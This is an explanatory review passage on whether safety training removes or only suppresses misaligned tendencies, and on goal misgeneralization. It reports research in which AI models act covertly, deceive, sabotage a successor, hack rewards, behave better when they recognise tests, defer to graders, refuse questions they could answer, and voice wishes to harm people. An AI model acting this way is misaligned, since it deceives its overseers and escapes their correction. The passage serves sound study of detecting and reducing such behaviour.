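The best-documented attempt to train a broad kind of misconduct out of advanced models is a September 2025 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI systems for deception. They trained two of OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, to avoid covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes the method, deliberative alignment. The models learned to read a short set of written principles, such as a ban on strategic deception, and to reason about them before acting.

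The training situations all involved one kind of covert action, secretly breaking rules. The tests were much broader. They comprised 26 evaluations with more than 180 environments, built by different researchers, and included sabotage and deliberate underperformance. The rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 percent in o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 percent in o4-mini. Training on a narrow set of situations thus changed behavior far outside that set, perhaps because the written principles applied to the test situations too.

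In conversations resembling ordinary use of ChatGPT, deception fell by only about half, from 31.4 to 14.2 percent. OpenAI cautions that the two kinds of test are not directly comparable and does not fully know why the improvement was smaller. Some serious misconduct also remained in the main tests. According to Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), the models sometimes acted covertly without considering the principles and sometimes after considering them. In a few cases they invented new principles.

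The models may also have behaved better because they recognized the tests. After training, o3 mentioned being tested in 4.5 percent of its reasoning records, up from 2.3 percent, and o4-mini in 5.5 percent, up from 0.9 percent. Covert actions increased when the researchers removed such remarks from o3's reasoning and decreased when they inserted them. If every additional record with such a remark would otherwise have contained a covert action, that would account for 2.2 of the 12.6 percentage points by which o3 improved, and 4.6 of o4-mini's 8.4. Explicit remarks therefore cannot explain the whole improvement, but a model may recognize a test without mentioning it.

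Apollo Research also reports an experiment in which researchers first trained o4-mini to pursue a hidden goal, sabotaging its supposed successor, and then gave it the training against covert actions. Afterward, the model mostly followed the principles, but testers who searched harder still found cases in which it broke them to pursue the earlier goal.

### Safety training after reward hacking

In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended. Golechha, Black and Bloom describe the study's design in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. The model first learned about possible cheats, either from its instructions or from further training on documents that described them. It then practiced coding tasks in which the cheats worked,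 such as making a program exit with a success code before the tests had checked its answers. Models that learned to cheat also misbehaved in unrelated evaluations.

MacDiarmid and colleagues then applied safety training based on chat conversations. The model behaved well in similar conversations but still misbehaved in some agentic tasks, where it acted through tools. More varied safety training worked better, and *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* lists it as one of three remedies that succeeded in the MacDiarmid study. The other two were preventing the cheating in the first place and inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that cheating is acceptable there.

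It is unclear how often reward hacking leads to broader misconduct. Golechha and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, repeated the experiment with open models. They easily reproduced the cheating, but the wider misbehavior was inconsistent. In an evaluation that gave the model a chance to frame a colleague, one small model misbehaved 65 percent of the time with one seed and 39 percent with another. In the other evaluations, the same two runs misbehaved at most 10 percent of the time. This replication is better evidence about how the problem arises than about whether chat training would fix it.

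### Removal and suppression

The two studies suggest different interpretations of what robustness training does. It may remove the hidden problem, as it removed the cow network's reliance on grass, which evolution could never aim to do. Or it may suppress a behavior in the settings where developers test it and leave the cause in place. This second effect would be the part of training most like biological buffering.

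A small model shows how the same training can either reduce a network's tendency to misbehave or hide it. Let u be the tendency and v the openness of a gate that controls whether the tendency affects behavior in the training settings. The network misbehaves there at a rate of u·v. If training lowers the loss ½(uv)² in small steps, the slopes with respect to u and v are uv² and u²v, so u² − v² stays constant.

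Suppose u starts at 0.9 and v at 0.5, so the difference between their squares is 0.81 − 0.25 = 0.56. Training ends with v near 0 and u near √0.56, or about 0.75. The rate of misbehavior has fallen from 45 percent to almost nothing, but only because the gate has closed. In a setting where the gate is still fully open, the network misbehaves about 75 percent of the time. If u starts at 0.3 instead, the difference is −0.16, and training ends with u near 0 and v near 0.4, so the tendency is gone in every setting.

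In the first case, the slope with respect to u disappears as the gate closes. More training in the same settings then stops reducing the tendency, just as selection can't remove variants whose effects a buffer hides. Training in settings where the gate is open can reduce the tendency further, which may be one reason varied safety training works better.

Real networks don't have a single number for a tendency or a gate, but developers face the same ambiguity because both results look identical in the training settings. OpenAI points out that a model trained not to deceive may have learned only to hide its deception better.

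### Behavior in untested settings

If training has suppressed a behavior without removing it, the behavior should return in settings where the suppression fails. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in *Conditional misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code, which causes emergent misalignment, and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. The resulting models could pass the standard tests and still give harmful answers to prompts that resembled the harmful training data by including cues from the code.

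Dubiński and colleagues saw the pattern just as clearly when they mixed the harmful and harmless examples in one training set. With 20 percent insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to 22.3 percent of general questions when instructed to format its answers as Python code. Without those instructions, the rate stayed below 0.4 percent, even with up to 90 percent insecure code. In another experiment, they mixed ordinary recipes with poisonous ones, all of them for fish. The model gave harmful answers to 8.7 percent of messages from a user bored on a fishing trip and to none from a user bored on a road trip. The researchers note that the harmless data also reduced misbehavior when the cues were present.

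The cue can also be a sign that someone is grading the answer. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a large Anthropic model on tasks that rewarded cheating. The model appeared aligned in evaluations without a clear grader or an opportunity to earn reward through misconduct, so ordinary behavioral tests gave little sign of its misalignment.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, developed a test for such dependence on a grader. They make two copies of a model and train them further on invented documents. In one copy's documents, graders reward behavior A while the developer wants B, and in the other's the preferences are reversed. If r is the share of outputs that show A, the measure is

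gap = r(grader wants A, developer wants B) − r(grader wants B, developer wants A).

A model that shows A 80 percent of the time in the first case and 30 percent in the second has a gap of 50 points in the grader's favor. A model that ignores both preferences has a gap of zero. Højmark and colleagues applied the test to versions of o3 saved during reinforcement learning, before any safety training. The gap tended to grow over the course of training. Late in training, whether the model kept a promise not to use a forbidden tool depended strongly on what it believed graders rewarded. Safety training might change only such a model's beliefs about what graders reward.

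A failure in an untested setting doesn't prove that training suppressed anything. Training may never have affected how the network handles that setting, just as it never affected the weight for glare. Good behavior in many dissimilar settings is stronger evidence of removal, provided the model doesn't recognize them as tests.

### Relearning

Researchers can also train the model further and see whether the behavior returns. In the small model of a gate, reopening the gate by 0.2 in the suppressed network brings misbehavior back to 15 percent, while raising the tendency by 0.2 in the other network brings it only to 8 percent.

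In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) taught models to cheat on multiple-choice questions by following planted hints. In GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, misleading hints then changed 70.3 percent of otherwise correct answers to the hinted wrong answer. Ordinary fine-tuning on honest answers reduced this to 5.9 percent. But in models fine-tuned this way, the cheating often came back easily when the researchers trained them again, either on the cheating examples or on unrelated reasoning problems.

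Another method reduced cheating to 2.0 percent, and its effect usually lasted longer. It takes answers in which the model has already begun to cheat, cuts them off at a random point, and rewards the model for recovering. This effectively adds the model's own partial failures to the disturbances used in training. In a smaller model with the same planted hints, however, ordinary fine-tuning held up better against large amounts of retraining on the cheating examples.

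Retraining on examples of cheating could teach the behavior anew, so researchers need to compare the treated model with one that never cheated. They can conclude that something of the earlier cheating remained only if the treated model learns to cheat faster. If cheating returns after retraining on unrelated problems, the new data cannot have taught it.

Some safety training erodes in this way. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) notes that even harmless fine-tuning can weaken it, and that mixing in safety examples does not reliably prevent the loss. In the covert-action study, however, further training on skills such as coding raised o4-mini's rate of covert actions only from 0.3 to 0.8 percent, far below the original 8.7 percent. Apollo Research adds that the model began to treat the principles slightly more like suggestions.

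*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on networks' internal workings, contrasts safety added late in training with safety built in early. Several researchers have argued that late fine-tuning often restrains a model's existing abilities without removing them. Later training cannot uncover an ability that a model never acquired, and models with safety built into pretraining resisted 10,000 steps of harmful fine-tuning on material about biological threats.

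### Internal measurements

The most direct evidence would come from inside the network. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) trained small language models on sequences from an artificial grammar, then fine-tuned them on sequences from the same grammar with some rules deleted. The models' behavior adapted quickly, with little change to the features they had learned. The internal representations that supported the old behavior deteriorated only after much longer fine-tuning, apparently because random changes to the weights slowly accumulated. This resembles how genetic drift eventually removes variants that selection cannot affect.

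An internal difference may explain only part of a behavior. *Behavior Beyond Text* reports that in four of five models, the internal signal behind written refusals was weaker when the model was choosing an action, and that a weaker signal predicted an unsafe tool call. But restoring the signal prevented only a minority of the unsafe calls in four of the five models, so something else about using tools must have contributed.

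The fact that a representation survives also doesn't prove that the model still tends to act on it. A model must represent what insecure code looks like to warn users about it, and deleting that knowledge would make the model less useful. Researchers therefore have to show that the representation still influences what the model does, for instance by altering the representation and checking whether the model's behavior changes.

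Fine-tuning on a narrow range of settings often appears to suppress a model's tendencies more than it removes them, while training on varied settings or from an early stage seems to change the model more deeply. Even where a tendency is suppressed, the comparison with buffered organisms holds only in part, because hidden variants differ from fly to fly, whereas every copy of a deployed model has the same suppressed tendency.

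## Erratic, uniformly wrong, or competent at the wrong goal

If training has only suppressed a tendency, a model may misbehave every time it encounters a particular new setting. This would be harmful but not erratic. A system is erratic if it acts differently when the same situation recurs and its actions do not consistently serve any one goal.

Unfamiliar conditions can lead to three other outcomes. In orderly decline, a system makes more mistakes, but its score on familiar inputs predicts roughly how many. In shared error, every system trained with the same recipe makes the same mistake. In goal misgeneralization, a system remains competent but works toward a goal that matched the intended one only during training. These outcomes can overlap. An orderly decline may consist largely of shared errors, and all the systems trained with the same recipe may learn the same wrong goal.

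### Equal errors with opposite makeups

Statisticians divide expected squared error into three parts. If f is a system's answer and y the correct one, and the two vary independently, then

E[(f − y)²] = (E[f] − E[y])² + Var(f) + Var(y).

The first part is the squared bias, which measures how far the system's average answer is from the average correct one. The second is the variance of the system's answers. The third is noise, the unpredictability of the correct answer, which no system can remove.

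Suppose two systems estimate a quantity that averages 10 and has a variance of 1. System A answers 12 or 14, and system B answers 8 or 14, each with equal probability. Both miss the average by 2 half the time and by 4 the other half, so their errors are the same size, but A's error comes mostly from bias and B's mostly from variance in its answers.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer | 13 | 11 |
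| Squared bias | 9 | 1 |
| Variance | 1 | 9 |
| Noise | 1 | 1 |
| Expected squared error | 11 | 11 |

Averaging nine independent answers divides the variance by nine. This reduces system B's error from 11 to 3, but system A's only to about 10.1.

The variance can come from differences between runs (B), from the randomness of a single model (W), or from both. Over all the runs of a recipe,

expected squared error = (bias of the average run)² + B + W + noise.

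Anyone who tests only one model will count its difference from the other runs as part of its bias. For example, the divided recipe produces some models that refuse a harmful request 90 percent of the time and others that refuse 10 percent of the time. If a refusal scores 1, compliance scores 0, and the correct answer is 1, both kinds of model have a variance of 0.09. But the models that usually refuse have a squared bias of 0.01, so variance makes up 90 percent of their error, while those that usually comply have a squared bias of 0.81, so variance makes up only 10 percent.

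### Orderly decline

In 2021, the evidence for orderly decline looked strong. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, compared the in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy of more than 3,000 models, from simple statistical classifiers to deep networks. On many tests, the two accuracies followed a nearly straight line,

Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) ≈ a + b · Φ⁻¹(familiar accuracy),

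where Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, and a and b depend on the pair of datasets. If a = 0 and b = 0.7, a model with 95 percent accuracy on familiar images will have about 87.5 percent on the new ones, and a model with 84 percent will have about 76.

The line accounted for 99.5 percent of the variation in new accuracy among 1,060 models tested on a reconstruction of the CIFAR-10 test set, and for 98.4 percent on satellite images from later years. Changing a network's size, training time or amount of training data moved it along the line but rarely off it. If hidden differences between models had large effects on these tests, models with equal accuracy on familiar images should have differed widely in accuracy on the new ones.

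Miller and colleagues suggest an explanation based on a simple model of the data. If the shift moves the inputs in a random direction unrelated to what a classifier has learned, and the inputs have many dimensions, the shift will hardly ever point toward that classifier's weaknesses. The possible deviation from the line shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, where d is the number of dimensions, so it is ten times smaller with 10,000 dimensions than with 100. An attacker who knows the classifier can choose a direction that exploits its weaknesses, and then the line no longer holds.

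The paper also reports exceptions. Models that were 95 percent accurate at familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50 percent, no better than guessing, to 95 percent on tumor slides from a new hospital. Averaging ten runs of each model did not remove the scatter, so the random seed alone cannot explain it. When the researchers added random noise to CIFAR-10 images, the line accounted for only 44 percent of the variation, compared with 93 percent when the noise had the same statistical structure as the images.

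The grammar experiment by Qin and colleagues later gave a sharper exception. With some training mixtures, all the runs scored perfectly on familiar sentences, but some succeeded on unfamiliar sentences and others failed. A line based on familiar accuracy cannot predict such a split. Orderly decline is therefore common on some kinds of test, mostly image recognition, but it is not a general law.

### The same mistake in every run

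Grass in photographs of cows is an example of a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but not elsewhere. Machine-learning researchers call reliance on such cues shortcut learning. When the data contain both a shortcut and the intended cue, training often favors the simpler or more prominent cue so strongly that all runs learn the shortcut.

Suppose a network outputs 3w₁ + w₂, where w₁ is the weight on a shortcut of strength 3 and w₂ is the weight on the intended cue, which has strength 1. The correct output is always 1. If both weights start at zero, gradient descent moves w₁ three times as far as w₂ and stops at w₁ = 0.3 and w₂ = 0.1. The shortcut then supplies 0.9 of the output, so on an input without it the network outputs 0.1 instead of 1. If the starting weights vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.05, this output varies by about 0.047. The hidden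 differences between runs are therefore much smaller than the error of 0.9 that the runs share.

The intended cue gains so little weight because the shortcut removes most of the error first, leaving little gradient for anything else. Researchers call this gradient starvation. The effect can be stronger in networks with several layers, because the connections that grow first also speed up one another's growth.

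Designers can't easily predict which cue a network will favor. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem in 89 percent of 102 trials, so it followed color more than shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, also used agents that saw mazes as images, but theirs usually followed shape more than color, and a cross attracted them more reliably than any other feature. A general preference for simple features may therefore lead different runs to favor the same feature without letting the designer predict which one.

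### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

The best-known demonstration of goal misgeneralization, by Langosco and colleagues, used CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, its only source of reward. During training, the coin was always at the right end. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the right end. They report that the behavior was consistent across random seeds, so it was also a shared error.

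Placing the coin at random in 2 percent of the training levels greatly improved the results. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that placing the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20 percent of each training level was enough for agents to find it wherever it was in a level. The agents had therefore failed because their training data was too narrow, not because they were unable to learn about coins.

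Langosco and colleagues compared two explanations of an agent's movements to tell whether it was competent but had the wrong goal, or was incompetent. Either the agent was trying to reach some location, or it was following a fixed rule without a goal. In a small grid world, an agent that went efficiently to the goal's old location had a 99.99 percent probability of being goal-directed. For an agent that got stuck after starting from a new position, the probability was about 7 percent. This calculation is practical only in very small worlds, where a computer can consider every possible goal.

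A competent agent may not have a single consistent goal. The CoinRun agent had two parts, an actor that chose its moves and a critic that estimated future reward to guide the actor's training. The critic gave its highest estimates to places next to the wall at the end of the level. But when the researchers made that wall passable, the actor ran through it all 114 times it got there. The actor had learned to move right rather than to stay by the wall the critic had learned to value. In another game, agents that needed keys to open chests collected far more keys than they could use, and some got stuck trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen.

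Brown and Young tested whether agents become erratic in new situations. They trained 108 agents to reach one or two objects in turn, each with a particular color and shape. They then tested every agent 100 times on each of the 276 possible pairs of 24 objects. Training had never required a choice between two rewarded objects, so the agents' preferences could have been inconsistent.

The researchers gave each object a score s and checked whether the scores could predict an agent's choices through

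P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s_A − s_B))).

If an agent picks A over B and B over C 73 percent of the time each, both score differences are about 1, so it should pick A over C about 88 percent of the time. No set of scores can fit an agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Brown and Young fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict which object an agent would pick more often in the rest. The predictions were correct for 89.7 percent of those pairs.

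This is good evidence against the idea that untrained choices must be chaotic, at least in simple mazes. Individual choices may still have been unreliable, because even an agent that fits the formula perfectly chooses almost at random between two objects with similar scores. Agents also kept some of their preference for features they had learned to value in the first stage of training, even after a second stage whose goal did not share those features.

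Language models show similar failures. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes an early case in Gopher, a DeepMind model that could ask for the values of unknown variables before evaluating an expression. It asked questions even when the expression had no unknowns. It had apparently learned to ask at least one question instead of asking only when a value was unknown.

A more recent experiment shows how training on one kind of task can make a model refuse another that it could do. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) taught a language model with one billion weights to imitate two characters. "Alice" answered questions labeled A and refused those labeled B, while "Bob" did the reverse. At first, the model played each character about half the time. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward correct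 answers only on questions labeled A. Accuracy on these rose from 40 to 63 percent, but when the same questions were labeled B, it fell from 40 percent to zero. The model still had the knowledge to answer the questions labeled B, but training had made it play Alice almost every time, so it refused them.

The researchers had deliberately built both characters into the model, so the experiment doesn't show how often such failures arise by themselves. But their mathematical model suggests how reinforcement learning could turn variation within a model into a consistent habit. Suppose a model follows policy i with probability wᵢ and this policy earns an average reward rᵢ. If r̄ is the average over all policies, and each probability is proportional to e^(ηᵢ), training changes the adjustable numbers ηᵢ at the rate

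dηᵢ/dt = wᵢ(rᵢ − r̄).

Suppose two policies earn a reward of 1 and a third earns 0, and they start with probabilities of 30, 20 and 50 percent. When training has reduced the third to 1 percent, the first is at about 82 percent and the second at only 17. The first two earned the same reward, but the first grew faster because the model used it more often. If the two behave differently in a new situation, the model will mostly do what the first one does, although the reward never favored that behavior.

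### Inconsistent errors

The Hot Mess experiments by Hägele and colleagues are the most direct evidence for erratic behavior in large models. The team sampled at least 30 answers per question from models that were current in 2025, including Anthropic's Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini. The questions covered science, general knowledge, programming and safety. The team measured incoherence as the share of error due to variance, leaving out noise, so system A above would score 10 percent and system B 90 percent.

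Incoherence rose with the length of the models' reasoning and, on programming tasks, with the number of actions they took. Difficulty could explain this, because models reason longer on difficult questions. The researchers therefore compared attempts at the same question, splitting them at the median reasoning length. The longer attempts were more incoherent, although both groups were about equally accurate. Giving models a larger reasoning budget, however, slightly reduced incoherence in most of them.

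Hägele and colleagues tested Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion weights. The larger models' errors were less incoherent on easy questions and more incoherent on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, they trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the minimum of a function. As network size increased, bias fell faster than variance. Hägele and colleagues conclude that larger models learn what to aim for sooner than they learn to pursue it reliably over long sequences of steps.

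Critics dispute both the evidence and the interpretation. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that comparing longer and shorter attempts at the same question still does not isolate the effect of longer reasoning. A long argument can often make more of the answer choices look plausible than a short one can, so the questions themselves might make errors more varied in longer attempts. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* objects that the measure combines failures with different causes and remedies.

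The forum post *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* argues that coherence stayed the same or increased with model size in most experiments, and that the paper emphasized the exceptions. In the comments, one of the paper's authors replied that two of the three main comparisons showed a clear increase in incoherence, but agreed that greater intelligence has no consistent effect on it. Another author conceded that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise. The revised paper calls its measure "error-incoherence".

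The more important objection, raised earlier, is that a model with inconsistent errors may still have a goal, because it can count as highly incoherent and still nearly always hit its target. The author replied that when such a model pursues an unwanted goal, the goal should at least differ between attempts. This is reassuring only if the target is harmless. Hägele and colleagues also warn that bias may come to dominate when developers reward the wrong thing, because a more capable model will then achieve it more consistently.

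These experiments varied task difficulty and reasoning length, not novelty, so they don't test whether unfamiliar conditions make behavior erratic. They also don't compare separate training runs. They do show that models can be inconsistent on long or hard tasks, which matters because agents now often work for hours.

### Broad changes after narrow training

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to write insecure code. When asked unrelated questions, the model sometimes expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world. This effect, called emergent misalignment, looks at first like the erratic behavior that the argument from organisms predicts. Most of the model's answers were still ordinary. Schreiber and Goldstein note that about 20 percent were misaligned on eight questions chosen afterwards because they gave interesting results, and about 6 percent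 on 48 questions chosen in advance.

Their own experiments suggest that the effect varies more between models than between runs of the same model. Only models with more than 200 billion weights became significantly misaligned with both seeds. In the largest, DeepSeek-V3.1, insecure code lowered the alignment score by 3.1 points on a ten-point scale with one seed and 4.4 with the other. In Qwen3-235B, the drops were 1.0 and 1.2 points. When the researchers used reckless medical advice instead of insecure code, all 12 models they tested became misaligned.

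Misalignment usually appeared late in fine-tuning. In the affected runs, the models had learned an average of 93 percent of the coding task before their answers to other questions became measurably worse. In most cases, a developer could have avoided the misalignment and kept nearly all of the new skill by stopping earlier.

The changes also follow a pattern across questions. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, recorded how a model represented 822 questions before any harmful fine-tuning and measured each question's distance from the center of the fine-tuning data. They then fine-tuned the model and had another model rate how evil its answers were. Questions closer to the center tended to receive answers rated more evil. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between distance and evil rating averaged −0.73, where −1 is a perfect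 inverse relationship, compared with −0.07 without the harmful fine-tuning.

Individual questions are less predictable than this figure suggests, because Li and colleagues averaged the ratings over groups of up to 20 questions and reported the result from the best-performing layer of the network. In earlier work, Zhang and colleagues treated each question separately and found that the representations before fine-tuning explained only 20 to 50 percent of the differences in alignment between questions, which is still far more than they would explain if the behavior were erratic.

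Small features of the data had large effects. Li and colleagues found that presenting the same content as code or as advice changed the rate of misalignment by about half on average. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few harmless examples seemed to cure misaligned models almost at once, but this effect depended largely on the length of the answers in the training data. Developers who don't know which features matter may be surprised by the results, even if the same data would produce them again.

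### Flies and sea turtles

In new conditions, revealed genetic variation adds to the variance part of the error formula by making individuals differ. Heat, for example, broke a vein in a third of Waddington's flies and left the rest unaffected. Evolutionary mismatch adds to the bias, because a response that served a species well in its past environment fails in the new one, and most individuals fail in the same way.

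Sea turtle hatchlings find the water by crawling toward the brightest part of the horizon, which on a natural beach at night is usually over the sea. On a beach with street lights, the same response leads them inland. This error doesn't require hidden genetic differences, and the hatchlings crawl inland as competently as they would have crawled to the water. Langosco and colleagues draw a similar comparison with people, who care more about food and love than about having as many descendants as possible.

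A single change in environment can lead individuals to make the same mistake and also reveal differences between them. Almost everyone likes sweet and fatty food, which was scarce for most of human history, but people differ genetically in how much weight they gain when it is plentiful. Biology therefore gives no general reason to expect individuals to differ rather than all make the same mistake. The argument from organisms reaches its conclusion partly by using only examples in which individuals differ.

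Language models may be more uniform than people when they choose their own goals. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) compared people with five models. People explored gradually and differed from one another, while most models either kept using the first solution they found or performed poorly. Instances of the same model varied little, as expected of copies with the same weights.

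### What the outcomes imply about maximizers

A coherent maximizer chooses whatever best serves one set of preferences. The four outcomes are evidence about this to different degrees.

| Outcome | Does it suggest a coherent maximizer? |
|---|---|
| Orderly decline | No evidence either way, since accuracy counts mistakes without showing what they have in common |
| Shared error | Little evidence, since a classifier can repeat a mistake without pursuing anything |
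| Goal misgeneralization | Evidence for one, at least within the tested situations, but with the wrong goal |
| Erratic behavior | Evidence against one, unless the varied actions all serve the same end |

The exception in the last row is important. A good poker player bluffs unpredictably to win, and a model that tries a different plan each time may still be aiming for the same result. Low variance can be equally misleading, because a broken model may always give the same answer. To identify a maximizer, researchers need to change the obstacles and opportunities and see whether the system adjusts its actions to reach the same result.

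Hidden variation alone cannot determine which of these outcomes will occur. Suppose an agent like the one in CoinRun values a place at w₁ if it contains the coin and w₂ if it is the right end of the level. In training, the two always coincide, so the data fix only the sum of the weights, say at 2. Now the coin is somewhere else, and the agent chooses the coin over the right end with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−(w₁ − w₂)/T)),

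where T = 0.2 measures the randomness of its choices. A run with w₁ = 1.6 and w₂ = 0.4 goes to the coin 99.8 percent of the time. A run with the weights reversed goes to the right end just as reliably. A run with weights of 1.05 and 0.95 goes to the coin only 62 percent of the time and looks erratic. All three behaved identically in training, and they differ only in a direction that training left undetermined.

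The first two agents act as coherent maximizers in this game, but they have different goals. If every run starts with small weights and the right end is the more prominent cue, all the resulting agents will go right, with hardly any hidden variation between them. If the undetermined weights control steering instead of goals, a new kind of obstacle may leave the agent stuck, whatever its goal.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes the same ambiguity in a more realistic task. An agent trained on labels that are always correct could learn to give the correct label or to predict the label that a human engineer would give. Both strategies work perfectly in training and produce different labels only on adversarial code. An agent could apply either one skillfully and consistently.

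Predicting what a network will do requires knowing which parts of its behavior training left undetermined, whether the training recipe still biases all runs toward the same behavior, and how the network turns the remaining differences into actions. Measuring how much runs differ is not enough to establish this. Researchers can learn some of it by repeating a new test on one model and then on retrained models. Whether a consistent model is pursuing a goal is a separate question, which they can investigate by moving the coin.
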